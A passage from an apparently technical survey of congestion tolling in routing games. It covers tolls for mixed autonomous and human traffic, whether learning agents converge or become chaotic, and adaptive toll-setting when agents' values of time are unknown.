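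The factor is much closer to 1 when most of a link's delay does not come from congestion. If each link's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its load, the factor is 1 + q, where q is the share of a lone user's delay that depends on load, taken from the link where that share is largest. For example, if every link takes 9 minutes plus 1 minute for each user, then q = 1/10 and the factor is 1.1. Paccagnan and Gairing find that the factor is also close to 1 in commonly used models of real road networks.

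Adding agents does not by itself remove the problem, because equilibria approach those of the negligible-agent model only if each agent's effect on congestion shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the worst cases in the table, the networks grow too, so each agent still affects congestion on the links it uses. For example, when a thousand jobs are spread over a thousand machines, each machine still has only about one job.

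### Human drivers and autonomous vehicles on the same roads

Agents can also differ in how much congestion they cause. Autonomous vehicles may follow one another more closely than human drivers do, and so take up less of a motorway's capacity. On a street with many pedestrians and cyclists, this advantage may be smaller or reversed. Charging autonomous and human-driven vehicles the same tolls can leave a large efficiency loss even in the standard model of mixed traffic, where each vehicle has a negligible effect on congestion and everyone values delay alike.

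*Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2019) gives an example with two roads, one unit of human-driven traffic and one unit of autonomous traffic. The delay on road 1 is k times the human-driven traffic plus the autonomous traffic. The delay on road 2 is the human-driven traffic plus k times the autonomous traffic. Suppose k = 3. If autonomous vehicles take road 1 and human drivers take road 2, both roads have a delay of 1 and the total is 2. If the two groups swap roads, both delays are 3 and the total is 6. Both allocations are equilibria without a toll, because the two roads are equally fast in each case and nobody has a reason to switch.

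An identical toll changes the relative price of the roads by the same amount for both groups, so it can't sort them. The toll that most improves the worst equilibrium is 1 on either road, and it lowers the worst total only from 6 to 5.75. It also raises the total in the best equilibrium from 2 to 2.75. For general k, the worst total under the best identical toll is

(7k + 3)/4 − 1/(k + 1),

which grows without limit as k increases, while the optimum stays at 2.

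In this example, the optimum is already an equilibrium without a toll, so the loss comes from agents settling into a worse equilibrium. With several destinations, there may be no identical tolls that make the optimum an equilibrium. Lazar and colleagues cite a network, found by Mehr and Horowitz, where this happens.

Charging the two types different tolls solves the problem on parallel roads. Lazar and colleagues prove that the optimal flow mixes the types on at most one road, except in special cases. The planner can then use very high tolls to keep each type off the roads it doesn't use in the optimal flow. In an example with a highway, an urban road and a residential road, the worst equilibrium without tolls has a total delay of 25.6, and every road takes 5 units of time. With the tolls, the total delay is 12.9 and no road takes more than 2.8 units. Everyone pays the same toll on the urban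 road, which both types use.

Lazar and Pedarsani (2021), in *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, found that the tolls on parallel roads hardly need to differ. In the two-road example, a tiny extra charge for human drivers on road 1 and for autonomous vehicles on road 2 is enough. If any human drivers used road 1, it would have to be slightly faster than road 2 to offset the charge. But then all the autonomous vehicles would also choose road 1, making it the slower road. The same argument rules out autonomous vehicles on road 2, so only the optimum remains, with human drivers on road 2 and autonomous vehicles on road 1. The planner could replace the charge with a small random gift to drivers who follow route advice.

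Lazar and Pedarsani prove that a fixed toll for each vehicle type makes every equilibrium optimal in networks of any shape, with any number of destinations, when delays rise linearly. Each type pays its own marginal-cost toll, calculated at the optimal flow. These tolls can differ greatly between types, which raises concerns about privacy and fairness. Human drivers would probably pay more, even though the users of autonomous vehicles may be richer.

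The tolls must be fixed at their optimal values. If each type's marginal-cost toll varies with the current traffic, a bad allocation can be an equilibrium because total delay here, like value-weighted delay, is not a convex function of the flows. Lazar and Pedarsani construct a two-road network in which the total delay at such an equilibrium is at least k/(2√k − 1) times the optimum. This bound is about 1.2 for k = 3 and grows without limit as the difference between the vehicle types increases.

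## Do learning agents settle on the flow the toll was meant to produce?

A toll can make the best flow an equilibrium without leading agents to it. On Pigou's two links with the correct toll of 0.5, agents that always choose the link that was cheaper the day before all switch together and never reach the even split. Agents that react less strongly to each day's costs do reach it. With steady flows and a fixed toll, the outcome depends mostly on how strongly agents react and only slightly on differences in how they value time. With queues, the same toll can have several equilibria, and agents may settle on a bad one.

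### Why cautious learners converge

Convergence proofs usually rely on a potential function, a single number computed from the whole flow that falls whenever a few agents move to a cheaper route. For identical agents and fixed tolls, the potential is the sum that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found (the area under each link's delay curve up to its load), plus all the tolls paid. If a share x of the traffic uses link 1, this comes to

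x²/2 + (1 − x) + 0.5·x,

which is lowest at the even split. The function is convex, so it has no other low point where agents could get stuck.

Differing values of time do not destroy the potential. Dividing an agent's cost by its value of time leaves its preferences unchanged. The delay then counts equally for everyone, and only the toll differs between types. Take the population in which 70% of agents value delay at 2 and 30% at 0.5, with the correct toll of 1. If h and l are the amounts of high-value and low-value traffic on link 1, the potential is

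(h + l)²/2 + (1 − h − l) + h/2 + 2·l.

It is lowest at h = 0.5 and l = 0, which is the delay optimum.

This works because the toll is fixed. If the toll rises with the load, its equivalent in delay rises by different amounts for different types, and in general no potential exists. The same problem arises when a link's delay depends on which types use it as well as on the total load. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* (2013) identifies when such games have a potential and gives tolls that guarantee one, including tolls that are the same for every type.

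*Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) notes that when indivisible agents switch one at a time, each to a route it prefers, every switch lowers the potential, so the switching must eventually stop. But the agents may stop at a bad equilibrium, like the two users who both stay on their detours. Finding any equilibrium at all can be so hard that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

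### What low regret guarantees

An agent's average regret is its average cost minus the average cost of using the best single route every day. On the two tolled links, the agents' average regret is at least the average of (x − 1/2)². Total delay on any day is 0.75 + (x − 1/2)², so average total delay exceeds the optimum of 0.75 by at most the agents' average regret.

If average regret falls to 0.01, average total delay is at most 0.76. Link 1's load is then within 0.2 of the even split on at least three quarters of the days. Low regret therefore keeps the load close to equilibrium on most days, but it can still be far from equilibrium on any particular day.

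Average loads alone are much weaker evidence. The agents that all switch together put half the traffic on link 1 on average, as the planner intended, but total delay is 1 every day and their average regret is 0.25.

*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) uses a similar inequality for networks whose delays rise linearly with load. Under the optimal tolls, the excess total delay is at most the total amount that agents lose by not using their cheapest routes. Agents start with beliefs about delays and learn from experience. As they become more patient, the population's stationary states, where learning can come to rest, approach the Wardrop equilibria. This does not prove that a population starting elsewhere will reach a stationary state.

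### When agents react too strongly

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each agent keeps a weight for every link. After each round, it multiplies each weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that link's cost, then chooses links with probabilities proportional to their weights. The learning step ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent reacts to costs.

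With two links whose delays rise linearly, two numbers determine what happens. One is b, the share of traffic on link 1 at equilibrium. The other is

a = k·ln(1/(1 − ε)),

where k is the amount by which link 1's cost rises relative to link 2's when all the traffic moves to link 1. Each round multiplies a small deviation from b by about 1 − a·b·(1 − b). If this factor is below −1, agents overshoot by more each time, so the equilibrium is unstable when

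a > 2/(b·(1 − b)).

The links in the main model have no tolls, but Chotibut and colleagues note that their analysis also holds when a constant is added to the delay. A fixed toll is such a constant, so the threshold applies to Pigou's links too. Suppose one unit of delay is 100 seconds, and agents count costs in seconds and value each second at 1. Link 1 then takes 100x seconds, link 2 takes 100, and the correct toll is 50. This gives k = 100 and b = 1/2, so the equilibrium is unstable when a exceeds 8, which happens when ε exceeds about 0.077.

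| Toll | Learning step ε | Long-run share on link 1 | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100% | 100 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 50% | 75 |
| 50 | 0.1 | Alternates between 12% and 88% | 90 |
| 50 | 0.2 | Alternates between 0.4% and 99.6% | Almost 100 |

In the last row, the toll saves almost no time, but agents still pay an average of 25 each per round. They are worse off than with no toll unless the planner refunds the money.

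The toll makes the instability possible. Without it, all agents end up on link 1 and stay there, but the correct toll splits them evenly between the links, and they can overshoot that split in either direction. The equilibrium under the correct toll also becomes unstable at a lower value of a than under any other toll on link 1. For example, a toll of 10 would put 90% of the traffic on link 1, and the equilibrium would stay stable until a reached about 22.

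When the equilibrium is an even split, the load at worst alternates between two states. At any other split, strong enough reactions produce chaos. With 70% of the traffic on link 1, the equilibrium loses stability at a = 9.5. As a rises further, the load first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and later becomes chaotic. It is chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again.

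Even then, the average load on link 1 converges to b. Under this learning rule, the logarithm of x/(1 − x) falls by a·(x − b) each round. Since x stays away from 0 and 1, the logarithm stays bounded, so the deviations from b must average to zero over time. A planner who looked only at monthly averages would see the intended split, even if nearly all the traffic moved from one link to the other every day.

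These results extend to networks with many parallel links, to indivisible agents, and to delays that rise as a power of the load, although in that last case the average cost of the links evens out, not necessarily their average load. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) finds chaos under a much wider class of learning rules. In one numerical example, agents that start near the equilibrium converge to it, while some other starting points in the same game lead to cycles or chaos. A trial in which agents started close to the intended flow could therefore give a planner false confidence. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds, however, that memory loss can prevent chaos.

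### Do smaller steps solve the problem?

Agents could reduce ε over time, for instance by setting it to 1/√n in round n. In the example with delays of up to 100 seconds, ε would then fall below the threshold after about 170 rounds. If all delays and the toll were ten times as large, this would take nearly 16,000 rounds. A daily commuter would need 43 years to complete that many rounds, while a program that sends a request every second would need less than five hours.

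Chotibut and colleagues note that rising demand can cancel out the shrinking steps. In their basic model, delays are proportional to total traffic, so a growing population raises a. If the population grows in proportion to √n, the system can remain chaotic forever. They also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related rule failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choices.

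The problem comes from agents reacting at the same time in separate rounds. In continuous time, agents can correct their choices before they overshoot. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) gives an example in which convergence is guaranteed even though the toll adjusts while agents learn.

### Agents that differ

Learning agents can fail to settle even when they don't all react in the same way. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) let agents differ in their learning steps and in the probabilities with which they first choose each link. They prove that the population converges if everyone learns slowly enough. If everyone learns fast enough and the two links have different delay functions, the result is chaos.

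In one simulation with 999 types of agent, the fastest of which learned seven times as fast as the slowest, behaviour was still erratic after 20,000 rounds, but the average costs of the two links evened out quickly. The population's average load always converges to its equilibrium value, but the average for a single type may not. Some types may therefore use the faster link more often than others only because of where they started or how fast they learn.

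The model covers agents that value delay differently only when there is no toll. In that case, an agent that values delay at 2 reacts exactly like one that values it at 1 but has a larger learning step. With a toll, the two agents also disagree about which link is cheaper.

For the population with 70% high-value agents, the correct toll is 100 when delays are in seconds. Link 1 always costs low-value agents more than link 2, so they gradually stop using it. Only the high-value agents can then overshoot, and their equilibrium becomes unstable when ε exceeds about 0.068. With the correct toll in each case, this threshold would be 0.077 if everyone valued a second at 1, and 0.039 if everyone valued it at 2. Differing valuations therefore don't cause learning to fail in this example. The mixed population is more stable than one with only high-value agents because fewer agents react.

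### Queues can leave several equilibria

When traffic forms queues, a fixed toll can lead to several equilibria even if all agents value delay alike. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch) gives an example in which agents set out for the same destination at a rate of 2 a minute. Each chooses between a link that takes no time but has a toll of 2 and a free link that takes 1 minute. Both lead to a final link that lets through 1 agent a minute, so a queue grows there. Each agent would pay 1 to avoid a minute of delay.

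In one equilibrium everyone pays the toll, and in the other nobody does. The table shows the costs for an agent that sets out at minute t.

| | Everyone pays | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time on the first link | 0 | 1 |
| Toll | 2 | 0 |
| Wait at the final link | t | t |
| Total cost | t + 2 | t + 1 |

If everyone pays, an agent that takes the free link saves 2 but travels for an extra minute and joins a queue that has grown by another minute, so it gains nothing. If nobody pays, an agent that sets out after the first minute can pay 2 to save a minute of travel and a minute of waiting, so it gains nothing either. During the first minute, the queue is too short to make paying worthwhile.

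Paying the toll lets an agent overtake others who set out earlier on the free link. When everyone pays, nobody overtakes anyone, and each agent has spent 2 to save a minute worth 1. Without tolls, agents with the same origin and destination cannot overtake one another in equilibrium. An agent's cost then depends only on the agents that set out before it, and every equilibrium has the same costs.

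Agents are better off in the equilibrium where nobody pays, but a planner who wants to minimise total delay prefers the one where everyone does. If the planner returned the revenue in equal shares, each agent would get back 2 when everyone pays. Its cost would then be t, compared with t + 1 when nobody pays, so agents would prefer the equilibrium where everyone pays too. Posting the toll does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

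A second example has the same layout, but the tolled link has a toll of 1 and can carry only 1 agent a minute. Rosner and colleagues construct an equilibrium that never reaches a steady state, in which every queue would change at a constant rate from then on. The waiting time on the tolled link rises to 1/3 of a minute, then 4/9, then 13/27, and approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. Each phase removes two thirds of the remaining gap, so the flow soon becomes almost steady. Without tolls, an equilibrium with a constant inflow reaches a steady state in finite time.

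Rosner and colleagues also show how to compute a steady state with a linear programme. The flow stays in that state if the network starts with suitable queues and traffic on its links, rather than empty. These results all assume constant tolls, one origin, one destination and a single value of time. How efficient these equilibria are in general is still unknown, and the analysis does not cover how agents might learn to reach one.

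### Permitting the best flow and excluding the others

Tolls that vary over time can have the same weakness. Frascaria and Olver point out that their tolls for agents who choose when to leave make the best flow an equilibrium but do not always rule out worse equilibria.

Suppose 2 agents a minute arrive at a junction and can take either of two links. The fast link takes 1 minute and has a capacity of 1 agent a minute. The slow link takes 2 minutes and has room for everyone. In the best flow, half the agents use each link, nobody waits, and the average delay is 1.5 minutes. A toll of 1 on the fast link makes its toll plus delay equal to the delay on the slow link, so the best flow is an equilibrium. But everyone taking the slow link is also an equilibrium, with an average delay of 2 minutes. That is no better than the result without a toll, when a queue builds up on the fast link until it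 takes 2 minutes as well.

A Vickrey queue takes the same time at any load up to its capacity, so learners who use multiplicative weights would see equal costs and keep their current probabilities, however few of them used the fast link. This cannot happen on Pigou's links, because link 1 gets faster as agents leave it, which draws some of them back.

In this example, the planner can nearly solve the problem by setting the toll slightly too low. With a toll of 0.9, the fast link is the better choice until a queue of 0.1 minutes forms, so once that queue has built up, every equilibrium uses the link's full capacity. The average delay is then 1.55 minutes.

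Frascaria and Olver's own solution is to divide each link into lanes whose sizes can change over time, and to set a separate toll for each lane. Very high tolls on some lanes can then keep any link from carrying more traffic than it does in the optimal flow. In the example, half the slow link's traffic would have to move to the fast link, the only alternative. They prove that, with their original tolls on the remaining lanes, the optimal flow is the only equilibrium. Like their result on the original tolls, this theorem covers only identical agents with one origin and one destination. They consider such tolls far from anything imaginable in realistic traffic, and leave open whether a simpler scheme would be enough.

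Learning agents may not reach an equilibrium even when it is the only one. Pigou's links with the correct toll have a single equilibrium split, but if agents react too strongly, their actual split alternates around it indefinitely.

### Policies learned by neural networks

None of these convergence theorems covers agents whose routing policy is a neural network trained by trial and error. The closest guarantee is for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward of each choice and updates the estimates from experience. A single agent is guaranteed to find the best policy if it keeps its estimates in a table, its learning rate shrinks suitably, and its environment follows fixed rules. When many agents learn independently, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

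Shou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games*, try to overcome this by taking the other agents into account during training. Each agent chooses its next link at each junction based on the time and its location, and a neural network estimates the remaining travel cost. Training also uses the traffic on the chosen link just after the agent enters it, as a summary of what the other agents are doing. The agents share what they learn, which makes it practical to train large numbers of them.

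The learned routes agreed with the dynamic equilibrium in four numerical examples. Two used a simple network, one with queues that spill back onto earlier links and one without. Another used a standard test network, and the last used the streets near Columbia University in Manhattan. This is evidence that neural networks can find such an equilibrium, but not proof that they will do so on other networks or after a toll changes the costs.

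The relation between regret and delay on the two tolled links applies to neural networks because it holds however agents choose their routes. If trained agents have an average regret of 2 seconds when the toll is 50, their average delay is at most 77 seconds, against an optimum of 75. A planner could therefore measure how well the agents have learned without knowing how their training works. The planner would need the costs of both links in every round, including the one an agent did not use.

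## How can a planner find the toll without knowing the agents' valuations?

The right toll on Pigou's link 1 is 0.5 if every agent values a unit of delay at 1, and 1 if they all value it at 2. A planner who doesn't know how agents value delay can still do fairly well with a toll that rises with the load, and can often do better by watching the traffic and correcting the toll. On the two links, a planner who knows what load link 1 should carry can find the toll from the loads alone if each correction is small enough. The main dangers are corrections that are too large and operators big enough to influence the corrections.

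### A toll for an unknown population

Suppose the planner knows only that values of time lie between 0.5 and 2. The best fixed toll on link 1 is 0.4. With this toll, 80% of the traffic uses link 1 if everyone values delay at 2, and 20% uses it if everyone values delay at 0.5. Total delay is 0.84 in both cases, compared with an optimum of 0.75.

A toll on link 1 equal to its load x does better. Agents who value delay at 2 are indifferent between the links when 2x + x = 2, so two thirds of them use link 1. If agents value delay at 0.5, one third use link 1. Total delay is 0.78 in both cases. The toll partly corrects itself because it falls as agents leave the link.

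Brown and Marden (2024), in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, study tolls of this kind on parallel links whose delays rise linearly. Each toll is the marginal-cost toll x·l'(x) multiplied by a constant. The best constant is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest values of time, which here is √(0.5·2) = 1. If r is the square root of the lowest value divided by the highest, total delay is at most

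4/3 · (1 − r/(1 + r)²)

times the optimum, for any number of links and any mix of values in the range. Brown and Marden (2024), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, show that fixed tolls cannot match this guarantee, even if the planner knows the whole network and lacks only the values of time.

| Highest value of time divided by lowest | Worst ratio with fixed tolls (at least) | Worst ratio with scaled marginal-cost tolls |
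|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.32 | 1.22 |

Without tolls the ratio is 1.33, so when values differ by a factor of a hundred, fixed tolls guarantee almost nothing.

A planner who doesn't know the agents' valuations can make up for it by charging larger tolls. Brown and Marden prove that a toll of κ·(l(x) + x·l'(x)) on every link can bring total delay as close to the optimum as the planner likes, in any network. This requires a large enough κ and some minimum sensitivity to money in every agent. The expression in brackets is the rate at which total delay grows with the link's load. When κ is very large, the toll far outweighs an agent's own delay, so each agent chooses the route that adds least to total delay.

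With κ = 10 on Pigou's links, total delay is at most 0.752 for any valuations of delay between 0.5 and 2. But the toll is at least 10 on both links, while the delay costs an agent at most 2. Brown and Marden note that tolls this high could stop people from travelling at all.

In Brown and Marden's simulation of a 13-link network, moderate tolls brought total delay close to the optimum. Total delay was 31% above the optimum without tolls, 19% above with κ = 0.1, and less than 5% above with κ of 5 or more. They also simulated 2,314 variations of this network, and with κ = 0.5, total delay was within 1% of the optimum in three quarters of them.

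If the planner must keep tolls below a limit, the best toll on parallel links with delay ax + b is a multiple of ax plus a smaller multiple of b. For valuations between 0.5 and 2, a toll of 2ax + 0.46b lowers the worst ratio from 1.04 to 1.02.

### When a toll makes congestion worse

The guarantees in the table assume that every link would carry some traffic if there were no tolls. Suppose only 0.4 units of traffic use Pigou's links. Total delay is lowest, at 0.16, when all of it takes link 1. If the agents value delay at 0.5 and the toll equals the load, only 1/3 of a unit stays on link 1. The rest moves to the slow link, and total delay rises to 0.18.

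*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) shows that on parallel links, a scaled marginal-cost toll never increases total delay if its multiplier is no higher than the lowest value of time, which is 0.5 here. But a multiplier this low can reduce delay less than a higher one. With one unit of traffic and agents who value delay at 2, a toll of 0.5x leaves total delay at 0.84, compared with 0.78 for a toll of x.

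Other networks have no such safe choice. In one example, two units of traffic can travel through a northern or a southern junction. The northern route begins with a link whose delay equals its load and ends with a link that always takes 1. The southern route has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. A connection that takes no time leads from the northern junction to the southern one, so an agent can also use both links that get congested. A separate road always takes 3. Without tolls, half the agents take the northern route and half take the southern one, everyone has a delay of 2, and the total delay is 4.

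Now suppose the planner adds marginal-cost tolls, and half the agents ignore tolls while the other half value delay at 1. In the equilibrium that Brown and Marden describe, the agents who ignore tolls all use both congested links and still have a delay of 2. For the others, delay plus tolls would be at least 3 on any route through the junctions, so they take the separate road, and total delay rises to 5.

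Brown and Marden prove that if a rule sets each link's toll from that link's own delay function and load, and improves the worst case over all networks, then it makes total delay worse than no toll in some network. The proof allows for agents who barely respond to tolls, but it doesn't cover a planner who uses information about the whole network or changes the rule after seeing the result.

### Moving the toll towards the current externality

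A planner can start with any toll and correct it as traffic responds. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, propose the update

new toll = (1 − β)·old toll + β·x·l'(x),

where x is the current load and β is a number between 0 and 1. The planner needs to observe each link's load and to know how steeply its delay rises at that load. It doesn't need to know how many agents want to travel between which places, or how they learn.

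The table shows the update on Pigou's link 1 with β = 1/4. All agents value delay at 1 and reach equilibrium before the toll changes again.

| Updates so far | Toll | Load on link 1 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |

When everyone uses the link, one more agent would cause the others an extra delay of 1. The first update adds a quarter of that, 0.25, to the toll. As the toll rises, fewer agents use the link and the extra delay falls. Each update halves the toll's remaining distance to 0.5.

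The toll stops changing only when it equals x·l'(x), the marginal-cost toll, so the equilibrium it produces is a delay optimum. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) prove that only one set of tolls has this property when every delay is convex and strictly increases with load.

The externality update can work where adjusting each toll in whichever direction lowers total delay gets stuck. Suppose two links both have delay x and the tolls are 2 and 0. Everyone uses the second link, and a small change in either toll moves nobody, so the planner can't tell which way to adjust them. The externality update with β = 1/2 changes the tolls to 1 and 0.5, because the crowded link has an externality of 1 and the empty one has none. A quarter of the agents now use the first link. The next update makes both tolls 0.625, and the traffic splits evenly,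 which is optimal.

The convergence proofs require the toll to change more slowly than the agents' choices. For example, in round k the agents might move a fraction k^(−0.6) of the way towards their new choices, while the planner uses β = k^(−0.9). Both steps shrink, but the planner's shrinks faster, so the agents face an almost constant toll.

On parallel links, the 2022 paper proves convergence from any starting point for agents who usually choose the cheaper route but sometimes err. The result approaches the optimum as errors become rare. For general networks, the 2025 paper proves convergence only when the tolls start near their final values and the agents start near equilibrium. It also requires every cheapest route to carry some traffic at the optimum. Both proofs assume that agents would reach equilibrium if the toll stayed fixed, so they don't cover agents that keep overshooting.

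The method has another limit when values of time are unknown, because its routing model treats one unit of toll as equal to one unit of delay for everyone. In the population where 70% of agents have a value of time of 2 and 30% have a value of 0.5, the right toll is 1, but the update stops at 2/3, with two thirds of the traffic on link 1. With the shares reversed, the right toll is 0.25, but the update stops at 1/3. Total delay is 0.78 in both cases, the same as under the fixed rule of charging x. The planner can therefore use the update without estimating demand, but the update doesn't show how agents value their time.

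### Raising and lowering prices from observed traffic

If the planner already knows the right load for each link, it can ignore externalities and compare the actual load with the target:

new toll = old toll + γ·(load − target),

or zero if this is negative. The step γ sets the size of the correction. For the 70% population, with a target of 0.5 and γ = 1, the toll on link 1 goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.925, and approaches the correct toll of 1. The load falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.54. The planner has used no information about values of time.

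The same step fails for the 30% population. The toll goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and 0.2, and alternates between 0.3 and 0.2 forever, with loads of 0.4 and 0.6. The marginal agents value delay at only 0.5, so a small change in price moves many of them. With γ = 1/4 the toll rises smoothly to 0.25. A planner who doesn't know the valuations can't tell in advance which steps will let the toll settle, and should start with small ones or reduce them when the load begins to swing.

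*Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves performance guarantees for this kind of rule when agents' values of time and destinations change randomly from one period to the next. Each link has a fixed travel time and a capacity, which serves as the target. Agents can stay at home at a cost. The planner wants to minimise value-weighted delay plus the cost of staying at home, without overloading any link.

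The rule comes from the same linear programme as the tolls for steady flows. In that programme, each link's capacity limit has a price, and load minus capacity gives the direction in which to adjust that price. The planner can therefore move towards the solution without knowing every agent's destination and value of time, knowledge the planner would need to solve the programme directly.

Jalota and colleagues compare the rule's total cost over T periods with that of a planner who has full information in every period. With γ = 1/√T, the expected excess cost, or regret, is at most

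(E/2)·(U + C)²·√T,

where E is the number of links, U the number of users and C the largest capacity. The accumulated overload also grows no faster than √T, so both averages per period shrink towards zero. With one link of capacity 1 and two users, the bound on average regret is 0.45 after 100 periods and 0.045 after 10,000.

The overload bound holds because each unit of excess load raises the toll by γ, which limits the accumulated excess to the final toll divided by γ. The toll stays bounded because nobody uses a link whose toll exceeds the cost of staying at home. No other method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, since random variation in demand alone can cause that much.

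These bounds are weaker than they look because they let a link's empty days offset its overloaded ones. Suppose 2 agents choose between a fast link that takes 1 minute and has room for one of them and a slow link that takes 2 minutes. If both value a minute at 1, both take the fast link when its toll is below 1, and neither does when it is above 1. With γ = 0.3, the toll climbs to 0.9 and then alternates between 1.2 and 0.9, so the fast link alternates between 0 and 2 agents. Its average load equals its capacity, but it never carries the intended one agent, and a smaller γ doesn't help.

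This problem disappears in the example when agents value a minute differently. If there are many small agents with the same total demand, and their values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the load on the fast link falls gradually as the toll rises. A toll that starts at 0.9 rises to 0.96, then to 0.984, and settles at 1.

Jalota and colleagues tested the rule on a model of the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, in which different groups of travellers had average values of time between $5 and $100 an hour. Over enough periods, the rule had lower regret and less overload than fixed tolls based on each group's average value of time. A cruder rule that changed every toll by 10 cents, regardless of the size of the excess, did only slightly worse and overloaded roads by about 8%. The highest tolls were between $2.40 and $2.70, and most roads had no toll.

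The simulation added no delay on overloaded roads. In one test the rule had negative regret, because travellers used short routes that were already full. The tolls kept most loads near capacity in the simulation, but the results leave out the congestion that the remaining overloads would cause.

### Reaching a target without the delay functions

The target-load rule doesn't use the links' delay functions. According to Brown and Marden, *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014), by Bhaskar, Ligett, Schulman and Swamy, shows that a planner who centrally sets all the tolls in a network can enforce a chosen flow without knowing how delay depends on load.

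Each trial of a set of tolls provides information even when it produces the wrong flow. Suppose all agents value delay at 1, and a trial produces load x on a link whose target is u. Any tolls that produce the target must satisfy

sum over links of (right toll − trial toll)·(x − u) ≥ 0.

The right tolls must be higher than the trial tolls, on balance, on links that were overloaded in the trial, because agents choose their cheapest routes both in the trial and at the target, and delay never falls as load rises. Each trial rules out all the tolls that violate this condition, so the planner can keep testing tolls near the middle of those that remain.

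With two links, the planner can find the toll by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, even if agents value time differently. For the 70% population, suppose the planner knows only that the right toll on link 1 is between 0 and 3. A toll of 1.5 gives a load of 0.25, which is too low. A toll of 0.75 gives 0.625, which is too high, and 1.125 gives 0.44, which is too low. After these three trials, the planner knows that the toll is between 0.75 and 1.125. Unlike the step-by-step rule, this method can't overshoot by more each time, but the planner must wait for the agents to settle after every trial, and some trial tolls may be far too high.

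The planner also needs a target. The flow that minimizes delay depends on the delay functions, so a planner who doesn't know them can produce a chosen flow but can't tell whether it is the best one. An operational target, such as keeping every machine below 80% of capacity, can be set without knowing the delay functions, but it may lead to a poor allocation.

Other methods learn from the equilibrium that agents reach after each change in the tolls. Maheshwari and colleagues place a 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues in this group, and note that such methods usually assume that agents have finitely many choices or that their costs are linear. The externality update doesn't need these assumptions, but the planner must know the slope of each delay function at the current load.

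### Adjusting a bottleneck toll from day to day

At a bottleneck, the planner has to find a toll for each finishing time, and it can see from the queue which tolls are too low. In the earlier example of 60 jobs that all want to finish at noon, the right toll peaks at 24. Suppose the planner starts with no toll. After each day, it raises the toll for each finishing time by 0.5 for every minute that a job finishing then had to wait.

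On the first day, the job that finishes at noon waits 24 minutes, so the noon toll becomes 12. If the jobs settle into the new equilibrium, that wait falls to 12 minutes and the next toll is 18. The toll then rises to 21 and approaches 24, while the waits at every other time halve in the same way. The planner measures only waiting times and doesn't need to know how much a job loses by finishing early or late.

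Too large a correction can still overshoot the right toll. If the planner added 2 for each minute of waiting, the toll at noon would jump to 48, twice the right level, and the planner would then need to lower the toll wherever capacity went unused.

When jobs value waiting differently, the queue is a less accurate guide to the right toll. If half the jobs have a waiting cost of 5 and the other half 1, the longest wait without a toll is 14.4 minutes, but the right toll at noon is still 24. The planner can make up the difference by correcting the tolls repeatedly. If the corrections end with no queue and the machine busy throughout the hour, the tolls are the slot prices of the linear programme, and the jobs are assigned to slots in the best way.

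The corrections are less certain to end there. The calculation assumes that jobs find the equilibrium between toll changes, which is doubtful given the instability that Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner found. If they don't, a planner might correct the toll in response to swings in behaviour that are unrelated to its level.

Jalota and colleagues' method avoids queues by letting agents choose slots directly. Each finishing time acts as a link with a fixed capacity, and its price rises when too many jobs request it. Their model fits if the costs of being early and late differ between jobs by the same proportion, so that each job's cost is its own value multiplied by a slot penalty that is the same for every job. The planner would still need a way to handle excess requests until the prices were right.

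### Agents that foresee the next toll

All of these methods assume that agents respond to the current toll and ignore their influence on the next one. This is reasonable for an agent too small to affect the load, although even a small agent may postpone a trip if it expects the toll to fall. An operator that controls much of the traffic can also influence later tolls by changing how much it uses each resource.

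In the earlier case, one operator controls 70% of the traffic on Pigou's links and negligible agents make up the rest. The planner adjusts the toll on link 1 to reach a load of 0.5 there. If the operator considers only the current toll, the toll settles at 0.3. The negligible agents all use link 1, and the operator sends 0.2 units there. The operator's total cost, including tolls, is 0.66.

An operator that understands the rule would send slightly less than 0.2. The load would then stay just below the target, so the planner would keep lowering the toll until it reached zero. The operator's cost would fall to about 0.60. Traffic would stay very close to the delay optimum, but the planner would lose its entire revenue of 0.15.

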